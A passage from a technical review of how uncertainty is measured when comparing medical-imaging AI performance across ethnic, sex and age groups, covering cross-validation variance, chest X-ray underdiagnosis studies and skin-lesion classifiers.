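Repeating cross-validation with new random splits reduces the influence of any one split. Twenty repeats of five-fold cross-validation produce 100 fold AUCs, and their average is more stable than the average of five. But the 100 AUCs are not independent, so dividing their standard deviation by √100 understates the standard error. In the group of 50, this gives about 0.02, while the true standard error is still about 0.08, because all 100 AUCs come from the same ten diseased patients. If there were no true gap, a test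 against the group of 2,000 that used the smaller figure would still find one in roughly two studies out of three.

### Why the standard deviation is not a confidence interval

The simplest objection is that the standard deviation describes how much single folds vary, while the reader wants to know how uncertain their average is. In the example, the usual formula divides 0.17 by √5 to get a standard error of 0.08, then multiplies by 1.96 to get a 95% margin of 0.15. The standard deviation happens to be close to the margin with five folds, but it is much larger than the margin with ten or a hundred.

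Dividing by the square root of the number of folds is also wrong, because it assumes that the folds are independent. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets have three quarters of their patients in common, and each patient who tests one model helps to train the other four. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show how this affects the variance of an estimated error rate. With n patients and K folds, it is

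variance = (1/n) × a₁ + ((n/K − 1)/n) × a₂ + ((n − n/K)/n) × a₃

Here a₁ is the variance of one patient's result, a₂ is the covariance between two patients in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance between two patients in different folds. The simple formula for the standard error keeps only the first term. For 100 patients in five folds, the weights on the three terms are 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. A covariance between folds of one eightieth of a₁ would double the variance, yet be too small to notice by looking at the results.

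In one simulation, Bates and his co-authors trained a simple classifier on 90 cases with 1,000 measurements each, only four of which mattered. Ordinary cross-validation intervals should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the 10% target.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance of a cross-validation estimate, computed from a single run, is unbiased for every distribution of data. This is because the covariance between folds moves all their scores up or down together, which in a single run looks exactly like a better or worse model.

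Bates and his co-authors address this problem with nested cross-validation, which measures the error of cross-validation directly. They set one fold aside, run cross-validation on the rest, and compare its estimate with the result on that fold. After many repeats, they average the squared differences and subtract the part due to the fold's small size. In a simulation like the one above, the resulting intervals missed about 13% of the time and were about 1.5 times as wide as the ordinary ones. However, with ten folds and 200 random splits, the published procedure trains 20,000 models, which would take more than two years of computing for a network that trains in an hour.

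These simulations measured the error rates of small statistical models, so the factor of 1.6 may not apply to AUCs from image networks. For a small ethnic group in a large training set, the shortage of diseased patients is probably the bigger problem, since it makes the standard error 0.08 even before accounting for overlapping training sets.

Each fold has a different model and different patients, so the spread also mixes the effects of both. André and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty about one trained model and uncertainty about the whole learning procedure, which includes the choice of training data and the random starting point of training. The first matters to a hospital buying a product, and the second to a researcher comparing training methods. The spread across folds doesn't isolate either one. Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation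 estimates the average performance of models from repeated training better than the performance of the particular model trained on the data at hand. They saw a similar but weaker effect in simulations of logistic regression, a simple method for yes-or-no outcomes.

In large groups, the spread can still show that training is unstable. A group of 2,000 patients with 400 positive images has 80 positive images in each of five folds, and sampling alone should make its fold AUCs vary by about 0.03. If they vary by 0.10, the models probably differ a lot. In the group of 50, sampling alone produces a spread of 0.19, so the effect of the same instability would be too small to notice.

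### An interval for the cross-validated AUC

*Computationally efficient confidence intervals for cross-validated area under the ROC curve estimates* (LeDell, Petersen and van der Laan, 2015) describes a faster method for the average of the fold AUCs. Like DeLong's method, it estimates the variance from how much the individual images' contributions to the AUC vary, but it compares each image only with others in the same fold. If a patient has several images, they must all be in the same fold, and the method treats the patient as one unit. It needs no retraining and takes less than half a second on 100,000 observations.

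This is consistent with Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem, which rules out only a formula that is exactly right on average for any data and any sample size. LeDell and colleagues need a formula that becomes right as the sample grows, provided the trained models converge. Their interval also has a more modest target, the average true AUC of the models actually trained on the folds.

The simulations used ten folds, each balanced by outcome, and 5,000 repetitions per setting. The 95% intervals contained the true value 94–95% of the time with 5,000 or more observations and 92–93% of the time with 1,000. Bootstrap intervals reached 95% with 1,000 observations, but only with at least 400 resamples, each of which required repeating the whole cross-validation.

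The smallest of these simulations had 500 observations, about half of them positive, whereas the group of 50 has only ten positive patients across five folds. With two diseased images in a fold, the formula measures each image's distance from an average that the same two images largely determine, so the distances come out too small. Under the Hanley-McNeil assumptions, the method would give this group an average standard error of about 0.065, when the true value is 0.083. The method is a good choice for the majority group, but it understates the uncertainty for the minority group, so a table that used it for both would make the comparison look more precise than it is.

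### How often papers report intervals

Most researchers report no interval. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 126 image classification papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. More than half gave no measure of uncertainty. Of the rest, 12% gave a confidence interval, which is fewer than 6% of all the papers. Only 13% ran a significance test.

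Standard deviations were the most common measure, but no classification paper calculated them on an independent test set. The researchers calculated them over cross-validation folds, over different training configurations or by an unclear method. Christodoulou and colleagues judge all of these unsuitable for drawing statistical conclusions. Reporting was no better in segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or a tumour. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) found a confidence interval in only one of the 221 segmentation papers at the same conference.

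These counts concern overall performance, and results for ethnic groups are based on far fewer patients. Among the classification papers with a test set, the median size was 500 images. A group that makes up a tenth of such a set has 50 images, as in the worked example, before they are split into folds.

Reporting requirements are stricter for commercial products, at least formally. André and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to give confidence intervals when they submit AI devices for approval.

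Small academic studies can also report how uncertain their results are. *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* tests a model on 50 patients, 12 of them with malignant tumours. The model detected 11 of the 12, a sensitivity of 91.7%, and the study gives a 95% confidence interval of 61.5% to 99.8%. It also states in advance that the test set is too small to show that one model is better than another.

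### Five random splits for glaucoma and COVID-19

Group results reported with a standard deviation can be hard to interpret, as *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows. Lin, Li and colleagues trained models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, on photographs of the back of the eye. They compared ordinary training with a method that concentrates on whichever group's patients the model currently ranks least accurately. For each task, they randomly split the patients five times into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and reported the average and standard deviation of each group's AUC over the five models.

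Repeated random splitting resembles five-fold cross-validation, but the test sets can overlap. With five random splits, about a quarter of patients appear in more than one test set, which makes the five results less independent than they look. About a third of patients never appear in a test set.

For COVID-19, AUC was lowest for patients who were neither White nor Black. For glaucoma, where the study had only two racial categories, it was lower for non-Black than for Black patients. A second network design gave the same pattern in both tasks, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on the choice of design. But the second network was trained and tested on the same image collections as the first, so this result is only weak evidence that the pattern would hold for other patients.

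The COVID-19 comparison uses much more data. The dataset contains 77,887 X-rays of 27,799 people, and the smallest racial group has 9,191 images. If patients in this group had the average number of images, each test set would include about 650 of them, about 270 with COVID-19. At an AUC of 0.85, the standard error would be about 0.016, small enough to detect a moderate gap. Lin and colleagues suggest that this group had the lowest AUC because it was the smallest. That is plausible, but chance also affects the smallest group's AUC the most.

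The 37,399 images in the glaucoma dataset come from only 1,636 people. Black participants account for 8,879 images, of which 773 are positive, so a test set has about 155 positive images from this group. If each affected person contributed ten of those, they would come from about 15 people. At an AUC of 0.85, the standard error for the group would then be about 0.065, compared with 0.020 if every image were treated as a separate patient. Readers can't tell from a standard deviation over five splits which of these is closer to the truth.

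In a third task, detecting abnormalities on MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, the researchers used the dataset's official split for all five runs. The test patients never changed, so the standard deviation reflects only differences between training runs. It could be close to zero even if the test set included very few patients from a group. The study's ± values therefore don't measure the same thing in every task.

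For a fourth task, detecting the eye disease late age-related macular degeneration, Lin and his co-authors chose not to analyse race. Only 25 of the 2,252 images of Black participants were positive, or about five per test set. Leaving the comparison out was better than reporting a mean and standard deviation for it.

Their main measure of fairness, which differs from the group AUC, is the chance that a diseased patient from one group scores higher than a healthy patient from the whole dataset. They report the difference between the best and worst groups. Their training method reduced this difference between racial groups by 40% for COVID-19 and 44% for glaucoma, but increased it by 32% for chest abnormalities. They give no confidence intervals for these percentages, and a small gap can change by a large percentage by chance.

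In the text, the difference between racial groups in glaucoma detection is 0.0096 ± 0.0257 under ordinary training and 0.0074 ± 0.0072 under the new method, a reduction of 23%, not 44%. The first standard deviation is also impossible for five runs, because five best-to-worst differences with a mean of 0.0096 can't have a standard deviation above 0.0215. At least one of the printed figures must be wrong, so it is unsafe to conclude anything from them about race and glaucoma detection.

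Lin et al. also take a lower AUC to mean that a group is more likely to be misdiagnosed, which doesn't follow because misdiagnosis also depends on the threshold.

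## Measured gaps in chest X-ray models

CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are the largest public image collections that record patients' race, so most work on separating ranking differences from threshold differences uses chest X-rays. The first studies compared error rates at a shared threshold, and researchers have since disagreed about what those error rates mean.

### Ill patients whom the model called healthy

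In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied the error of calling an ill patient healthy. They considered it potentially worse than naming the wrong disease. A misdiagnosed patient still sees a doctor, who may notice the mistake, but a patient the software sorts to the back of the queue may wait a long time for any care.

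Researchers trained a 121-layer DenseNet, a type of neural network, separately on 371,858 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR (a Boston hospital), 223,648 from CheXpert (Stanford Hospital), 112,120 from ChestX-ray14 (the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health), and all three combined. They could analyse race and insurance only in MIMIC-CXR, where the patients with a recorded race were 68% White, 19% Black, 6% Hispanic and 3% Asian.

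The analysis used a label called "no finding", which an image gets when none of the listed diseases is marked as present. A positive result therefore means a clear chest, and a false positive is an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and her co-authors set one threshold for all patients, at the value that maximised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct.

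In MIMIC-CXR, the model labeled ill patients as healthy more often if they were female, under 20, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. This error was often even more common among patients in two of these groups. For example, it was more common among Hispanic women than White women. In ChestX-ray14, the pattern by sex and age was different, and the error was most common among men and patients over 80. However, the hospital that supplied those X-rays admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying.

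The paper charts each group's rates with confidence intervals from five training runs tested on the same patients. Those intervals leave out the uncertainty from testing a limited number of patients. Lotfinia and colleagues later calculated that uncertainty for four groups defined by both race and sex. The error rate differed by 12.2 percentage points between the best and worst groups, compared with 1.7 expected by chance, or 3.6 after allowing for repeated X-rays of the same patient, so the gap is real.

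A second chest X-ray study suggests that broad categories hide further differences. *Addressing AI and Health Inequities in Radiology*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes work by the radiologist Paul Yi on two public datasets that record ethnicity or country of origin as well as race. Yi's team also found that models missed illness more often in Black and Hispanic patients than in White patients, and that results differed within every broad group, including White patients.

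Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the model missed illness most often in the same groups where it least often called healthy patients ill. They concluded that it was selectively underdiagnosing those groups, because a model that was simply noisier for them should make both errors more often. The pattern is evidence against noise, but a threshold difference would also produce it, as groups A and B in the toy example showed.

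They also calculated what share of the patients the model classified as healthy were ill. By this measure, the model did better for women than for men and for younger patients than for older ones, because illness was less common among women and younger patients. Which group appears disadvantaged therefore depends on whether the error rate is calculated among ill patients or among patients classified as healthy.

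### A reply about age and labels

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argued that the design of the 2021 study could not show where the gaps came from. Their simplest point is that age differences between racial groups could produce such gaps. In CheXpert, 7%, 9% and 9% of X-rays from White, Asian and Black women over 40 carry the "no finding" label, compared with 15%, 14% and 21% for women under 40. A model can learn from this that young patients more often have clear X-rays and give all of them a higher "no finding" score. A larger share of ill young patients then scores above the shared threshold and is wrongly classified as "no finding", and any racial group with younger patients will have more such errors.

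If this is the explanation, the relation between image and disease is the same in every group, and developers can correct the gap by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds. Wrong labels are a harder problem. Suppose a group has 1,000 ill patients, and doctors missed the disease in 100 of them, so their X-rays are labeled "no finding". A perfect model would classify all 1,000 as ill, but an audit would count 100 of those classifications as errors. A model that had learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes would classify those 100 as healthy and get a perfect score.

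Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned that the labels might be biased, and they described their result as a sign that models amplify doctors' underdiagnosis. Bernhardt and colleagues reply that a test set drawn at random from the same data can't establish this, because it contains the same mistakes as the training set. The labels are also noisy in general. When radiologists checked part of CheXpert, the software's "no finding" labels had an F1 score of only 0.76 against theirs.

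This objection applies just as much to reassuring results. Nearly all the studies in this debate test models on labels that software extracted from radiology reports, so a model with equal AUCs in two groups agrees equally well with those reports but may still be worse at finding disease in one group.

### Matching the test patients

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tried to measure how much of the gap comes from the mix of patients. They trained one DenseNet on CheXpert and another on MIMIC-CXR, tested them on 38,240 and 55,262 X-rays respectively, and set each threshold so that the false positive rate over all patients was 0.20. They looked at two labels, "no finding" and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

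They then resampled the test sets, drawing images at random with replacement until the White, Asian and Black groups had equal numbers and similar ages and disease prevalence. Black patients were on average 5 to 8 years younger than the others in CheXpert and 2 to 5 years younger in MIMIC-CXR. Each cell in the table gives the result on the original test set, then on the resampled one.

| Test set and label | Measure | White | Asian | Black |
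|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, no finding | AUC | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| MIMIC-CXR, no finding | Ill patients called healthy | 0.19 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.19 | 0.25 / 0.21 |
| CheXpert, no finding | AUC | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| CheXpert, no finding | Ill patients called healthy | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.23 / 0.20 |
| MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion | AUC | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.91 / 0.90 |
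| MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion | Sensitivity | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.79 / 0.80 |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | AUC | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.86 / 0.85 |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | Sensitivity | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.71 / 0.72 |

On the original test sets, the AUCs of the three groups were within 0.02 of each other in every comparison, while the error rates differed by up to 0.08. For "no finding", resampling removed most of the difference. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate at which the model called ill patients healthy was 0.06 higher for Black patients than for White patients before resampling and 0.01 higher afterwards.

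Resampling barely changed the gap for pleural effusion, where sensitivity remained 0.05 to 0.06 lower for Black than for White patients in both hospitals. Glocker and his co-authors concluded that their models are worse at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients. The CheXpert results weakly support this, with a resampled AUC of 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients. In MIMIC-CXR, however, Black patients had the highest AUC of the three groups, and their lower sensitivity came with a lower false positive rate (0.16 against 0.22 for White patients after resampling), as would be expected from a threshold difference.

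Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on X-rays from the other's hospital. On MIMIC-CXR, the network trained on CheXpert called 25% of ill Black patients and 19% of ill White patients healthy, the same rates as the network trained on MIMIC-CXR. Since 9% of the X-rays in CheXpert are clear, compared with 31% in MIMIC-CXR, they suspect that the gap comes from the composition of the test set. That is reasonable, but both training sets are more than three quarters White and use labels taken from reports, so a bias shared by both sets could also explain the matching results.

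Resampling does not add patients to a group. For Black patients in CheXpert, the 95% interval for the share of clear X-rays that the model recognised narrowed from 0.80–0.88 to 0.80–0.82 after resampling. The group still consisted of the same 879 people, so the narrower interval almost certainly comes from counting copies of an image as new images. The wider interval is more reliable.

The second limit is that resampling helps explain a gap but does not make it harmless, because the model still misses more ill Black patients even if the reason is that they are younger. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued that groups should have equal underdiagnosis rates even where the disease is less common in one of them.

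### Foundation models

Much recent software starts from a foundation model, a network that a developer trains on a very large collection of images and that others adapt to their own task with less data. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) tested one trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, over 700,000 of them from India. Its developers didn't release the network, so users send an image and receive features, a list of numbers describing the image, on which they can train their own classifier. The researchers trained three such classifiers on CheXpert and compared them with an ordinary DenseNet on the resampled test set.

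The summary measure was sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero for random guessing. For pleural effusion, the three classifiers scored 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than their average across all racial and sex groups. For "no finding", they scored 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women. These are relative drops, so they look larger than differences in AUC. The AUC for pleural effusion was 0.81 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients.

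The ordinary network performed better than the foundation model for every group and had a smaller gap, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.87. Its summary score for Black patients was about 5% below its average, and the foundation model roughly doubled that deficit. The sensitivity gap between White and Black patients was 0.06 with the ordinary network and 0.11 with the foundation model.

The disadvantage for Black patients did not extend to pneumothorax (air leaking into the space around the lung). The same three classifiers had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.84 for Black patients and 0.80 to 0.81 for White patients, though the Black group had only 146 positive images. The researchers tested only one foundation model, could not retrain its feature extractor, and had too little information about its training data to say where the gap came from.

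Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, examined CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with their written reports, without disease labels. On MIMIC-CXR, it classified ill patients as healthy more often if they were Black, female or aged 18 to 40, and it classified healthy patients in those groups as ill less often. This matches the pattern reported in 2021, although CheXzero was trained differently.

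The study also compared the model with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from CheXpert, and reported that the gaps between groups were much larger for the model. The p value for race and one heart-related finding was below 10⁻⁹⁰, which a sample of 666 images can hardly support. The test most likely compared the model's 1,000 bootstrap resamples with those of the radiologists, in which case the p value depends on how many resamples the researchers drew. If Black patients are as rare in the test set as in CheXpert as a whole, they account for about 36 of the 666 images, and only some of those show any given disease, so the comparison is valuable but needs far more patients.

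### 117 models in two hospitals

These studies each tested one or a few models, while Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 by combining nine public image encoders with 13 findings. An encoder, like the foundation model above, is a network that turns an image into features. For each combination, they left the encoder unchanged, trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on its features, and set one threshold for all patients, at the score that caught 80% of the positive images in the validation data. Because the labels are diseases, a false positive here is a false alarm.

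The patients with a recorded race came from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. With the two hospitals combined, the gap in false positive rate between the best and worst racial groups was significant in all 117 models. The median gap was 0.21, compared with 0.03 expected by chance. The AUC gap was significant in 40 models, with a median of 0.059 compared with 0.035 expected by chance.

The ethnic groups are spread very unevenly across the hospitals. All 552 Hispanic test patients came from Boston's MIMIC-CXR dataset, and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from Stanford's CheXpert. Comparing Asian with Hispanic patients in the combined data therefore largely means comparing Stanford with Boston. One model for pneumothorax raised a false alarm on 34 of 100 Asian patients' X-rays and on 11 of 100 Hispanic patients' X-rays, but nobody can tell from those figures how much of the difference has to do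 with ethnicity.

Testing each hospital separately changed the AUC results completely.

| Racial gap, best to worst group | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUC gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median AUC gap | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUC gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Median critical value for the AUC gap | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
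| Median gap in false positive rate | 0.118 | 0.059 |
| Median gap in false positive rate expected by chance | 0.038 | 0.029 |

No AUC gap was significant in either hospital. In the median model, the false positive rates of the highest and lowest groups differed by 12 percentage points in MIMIC-CXR and 6 in CheXpert. Much of this difference remained when Lotfinia and her co-authors compared only patients from the same hospital, with the same X-ray view and in the same age band. The gap in false positive rate was still significant in 88 models, but the AUC gap was not significant in any. The researchers also found no significant AUC gap between groups in skin and retina images.

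The group with the lowest false positive rate often had the lowest sensitivity too, so fewer false alarms did not mean better care. In MIMIC-CXR, the same group had the lowest value on both measures in 60 of the 117 models, about twice the 29 expected if the two were unrelated. Hispanic patients had the lowest false positive rate in 89 models and the lowest sensitivity in 61. The overlap was weaker in CheXpert, at 48 models against 39 expected, and Black patients usually had the lowest rates there. The 117 models share the same test patients, so these counts are not 117 independent pieces of evidence.

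The clearest example comes from patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR. Hispanic patients had a median false positive rate of 13% and a median sensitivity of 50%, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUC of 0.79 for Hispanic patients and 0.78 for White patients. The models seem to separate sick from healthy about equally well in the two groups, but at the shared threshold they miss more findings in young Hispanic patients.

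One weakness in the evidence for this trade-off is that neither hospital showed a significant racial gap in sensitivity, which a threshold difference should also affect. This may be because there are far fewer positive images than negative ones, which makes sensitivity harder to measure.

With the same method, the AUC gap between age bands was significant within hospitals in 64 models, so the method can detect a ranking difference when there are enough patients. The AUC gap between insurance groups was significant in 59 models but in none after the researchers compared patients of similar age, because patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, are much older than the rest. This doesn't refute the 2021 result for Medicaid, since Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had excluded Medicare patients because of their age.

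### Does race-balanced pretraining help?

A common suggestion is to train on equal numbers of patients from each group. Lotfinia and colleagues used three training methods to pretrain 22 encoders, some on all 180,300 MIMIC-CXR training images and some on a balanced subset with 5,576 images from each of five racial categories. In some runs they also edited the reports that accompany the images, either removing words about sex, race and age or adding a sentence that stated them.

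The gap in false positive rate hardly changed. Its median within hospitals was 0.089 for encoders trained on all the images and 0.096 for those trained on the balanced subset. In 78 comparisons of matched encoders, balancing changed the gap significantly in 15, widening it in seven and narrowing it in eight. Editing the reports made no significant difference. An untrained encoder with random weights had a median gap of 0.093. None of the 299 extra models had a significant racial AUC gap within either hospital.

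An untrained encoder gives the same gap, which is strong evidence that pretraining isn't the main source. This is weaker evidence against balanced data in general, because only the encoder's training data was balanced, and every final classifier learned from the ordinary, mostly White mixture of patients. The balanced subset was also less than a sixth the size of the full set, so any benefit from balance had to outweigh the loss of data.

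The training method had more effect than the balance. Encoders that learned to match X-rays with reports had an overall AUC about 0.045 higher than the others, and usually a higher AUC in the worst-off racial group. The gap in false positive rate changed significantly in 54 cases and was smaller in 51 of them.

Two of the nine public encoders had been pretrained on many of the test X-rays, one of them on 114,625 of the 125,992 chest images in the test set. With both excluded, the remaining 91 models still had no significant racial AUC gap within hospitals.

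### Counting X-rays as if they were patients

To check the test, Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among the patients, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. They did this 100 times for 13 findings and two encoders. A sound test should detect a gap in about 5% of these comparisons.

| Share of tests reporting a gap after shuffling | Patients resampled | Images counted as independent |
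|---|---|---|
| AUC | 6% | 13% |
| Sensitivity | 7% | 21% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 52% |

On these datasets, tests that counted every image as independent detected a gap in false positive rate about half the time when none existed. This measure is most affected because it is calculated from a very large number of negative images, which makes the standard error look tiny, even though several X-rays of one person tend to get similar scores.

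Lotfinia and colleagues examined 22 published studies and found nine that reported enough numbers to recalculate their gaps. Hardly any of the 34 AUC gaps were significant, but 36 of the 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate were. Chest X-ray studies supplied 21 of these 49 gaps, and 16 of the 21 remained significant after an adjustment for repeated images.

In CheXpert, the rate at which the model called ill patients healthy differed by 0.03 between racial groups, and the gap disappeared when Glocker and colleagues matched the patients by resampling. Once repeated images are taken into account, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.02, so there may have been little real difference for the matching to remove. In MIMIC-CXR the gap was 0.08, more than three times what chance would produce, and the matching there did reduce a real difference.

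Only six of the 34 AUC gaps are racial gaps in chest X-ray models. Twenty come from a single CT study, which compared age and sex groups for ten versions of a model trained with different levels of privacy protection. Thirteen of the 22 studies could not be used, five of them because they reported group results only in charts.

### Equal ranking, or too few patients?

These results could mean that the gaps between racial groups are purely threshold differences, or that there are real AUC gaps of perhaps 0.03 to 0.06 that the test sets are too small to confirm.

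The second reading can't be dismissed for MIMIC-CXR. The median critical value was 0.082, so the test would usually have missed a gap of 0.06. Lotfinia and her co-authors also added random noise to the scores of the smallest shuffled group to create a ranking difference. The test detected this difference 25% of the time when the noise produced a median AUC gap of 0.042, and 64% of the time when the median gap was 0.078. These rates are before the correction for multiple testing, which lowers them further.

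The median gap in MIMIC-CXR was also somewhat larger than chance would produce, 0.060 against 0.046. A true difference between groups could explain this. As a rough calculation, suppose the AUC of each of the four racial groups has a standard error of 0.022, which reproduces the chance gap of 0.046. If one group's true AUC were 0.035 to 0.04 below the others, the average observed gap would be about 0.060, but the test would find it significant in only about one model in five, again before correction. Finding no significant gap in 117 models is therefore much less surprising than it seems, especially as all the models were tested on the same patients. However, one unusual sample of patients could have raised the gap in every model at once, so the excess may also be chance.

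The CheXpert results support the first reading. The median gap was 0.034, close to the 0.033 expected by chance. If one of the three groups had truly lagged by 0.035 to 0.04, the typical observed gap would have been about 0.05. A gap of that size could still exist for particular findings, but it is unlikely to be typical in that hospital.

The data on performance gaps are good for Black and White patients and common labels. In the MIMIC-CXR test set used by Glocker and colleagues, the AUC for "no finding" was 0.85 in both groups, with 95% intervals of 0.84–0.86 and 0.84–0.85. These intervals may be somewhat too narrow because they count images, but a gap above 0.03 is still unlikely. For Hispanic patients, for Asian patients in MIMIC-CXR and for rare findings, the data fit both equal AUCs and a gap large enough to matter. No study described here shows that the groups' AUCs are equal within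 a margin chosen in advance, and Lotfinia and colleagues name testing for this as the next step.

Other acknowledged limits are that only two of the chest X-ray datasets record race, both from American hospitals, and that all the classifiers are simple ones on top of fixed features, with a threshold set at 80% sensitivity. Networks trained in full for one task and used at thresholds that doctors choose might behave differently. The single networks in the resampling study were trained in full and showed a similar pattern for three racial groups.

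Regardless of this dispute, the gap in error rates is well established in MIMIC-CXR and present, though smaller, in CheXpert. It is less certain than the first reading implies that adjusting thresholds would remove the gap, because Lotfinia and colleagues didn't test any such method. One of the nine studies they reanalysed tested a separate threshold for each X-ray view, which doesn't require knowing a patient's race. The sensitivity gap between racial groups in MIMIC-CXR fell from 0.077 to 0.042, but the gap in false positive rate fell only from 0.092 to 0.079.

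Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several objections to setting a separate threshold for each racial group. The hospital would need to know each patient's group, and the records are unreliable. Combining race with sex and age multiplies the number of thresholds. Where the groups' ROC curves don't cross at a suitable point, making both error rates equal means deliberately worsening the results for one group. The threshold is also hard to estimate reliably for a small group. With ten positive images, a threshold meant to catch 80% of them depends on where the second- and third-lowest scores fall.

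## Measured gaps in other kinds of medical image

Outside chest radiology, ethnic groups in test sets are usually much smaller. Their size is often closer to the ten positive images in the worked examples than to the thousands of X-rays in MIMIC-CXR. Breast imaging is the main exception. For the other image types, how to interpret a published gap depends mostly on how many patients are in the smallest group.

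### Skin

In 2022 Daneshjou and colleagues released Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 656 photographs of skin lesions, each labeled with Fitzpatrick skin type and whether the lesion was malignant. They used the photographs to test dermatologists and three existing classifiers: ModelDerm, DeepDerm and a network trained on the HAM10000 image collection. All of them ranked lesions less accurately on the darkest skin than on the lightest. Lotfinia and colleagues later calculated how large a gap chance alone would produce in groups of this size. The smaller group has 207 images, 48 of them malignant.

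| Tested on all images | AUC gap | Gap expected by chance | Rough 95% interval for the AUC gap | Sensitivity gap | False positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.09 | 0.053 | −0.04 to 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| DeepDerm | 0.11 | 0.054 | −0.02 to 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.15 | 0.052 | 0.02 to 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Dermatologists | 0.13 | 0.050 | 0.01 to 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

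The intervals are derived from the chance gaps, since two equally good groups differ by about 0.8 standard errors on average. None of the AUC gaps was significant after correction for multiple testing, which covered 36 gaps, most of them from other studies. Without that correction, the HAM10000 gap would have a p value of about 0.02. This is modest evidence of a ranking difference, and it comes from one small set of photographs.

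DeepDerm's sensitivity differed by 0.46 between the groups and its false positive rate by 0.30. If one group had had both more missed cancers and more false alarms, the AUC gap would almost certainly have been much larger than 0.11. DeepDerm therefore probably flagged a much smaller share of both cancers and benign lesions in one group, which is mostly a threshold difference. The HAM10000 network had the largest gap in AUC but almost no gap in error rates, so an audit of error rates alone would have missed the problem. Its chance gaps for sensitivity and false positive rate are so small that both rates must be close to 0 or close to 1, meaning that it gave nearly every image the same verdict.

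The dermatologists' gap suggests that one group's images were harder to classify than the other's. Among common diseases only, the dermatologists' AUC gap fell from 0.13 to 0.01, while the three classifiers' gaps were 0.02, 0.09 and 0.13. But the smaller group in that subset has just 16 malignant images, so each gap measured on the subset has a margin of error of about ±0.17.

Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, combined results from many more images. They reviewed 18 studies and used six of them to compare skin types. The pooled AUC was 0.89 for types I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI. The difference of 0.07 had a p value below 0.01, which implies a 95% interval for the difference no wider than about 0.02 to 0.12.

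The exact size of this gap is doubtful for several reasons. Two of the six studies have only proxies for skin type. Where a study did not record skin type, the review's rules allowed it to be inferred from the country or from descriptions such as "Asian". The rules place Taiwanese patients in types III–IV, which fall on opposite sides of the boundary between the two groups being compared. The review also includes a large study by Tschandl and colleagues, one of the six, in its comparison of AUCs by skin type, although it lists that study as reporting only accuracy.

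The entry for the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset also looks wrong. Tjiu and Lu give it 1,850 images and an AUC of 0.90, but the dataset has 656 images. If the AUC were 0.90, groups of this size would differ by about 0.035 by chance. The chance gaps of 0.052 to 0.054 in the table fit an overall AUC of about 0.7 or lower. A lower AUC on darker skin is still plausible because many separate studies suggest it, but the 0.07 figure is unreliable.

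Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant gap by skin type in AUC, sensitivity or false positive rate in any of eight classifiers. They built the classifiers the same way as their chest X-ray models and tested them on 2,394 images of skin types I–II, 1,917 of types III–IV and 689 of types V–VI. Nearly all the images came from Fitzpatrick17k, and 196 came from the Diverse Dermatology Images.

The pooled gap and this null result can both be right. The median critical value for the AUC gap was 0.074, slightly more than the 0.07 that Tjiu and Lu reported. If darker skin lowered the AUC by 0.07, each of these tests would have missed it about half the time, and more often after correction for the number of models. The null result still makes a gap well above 0.10 unlikely for these classifiers.

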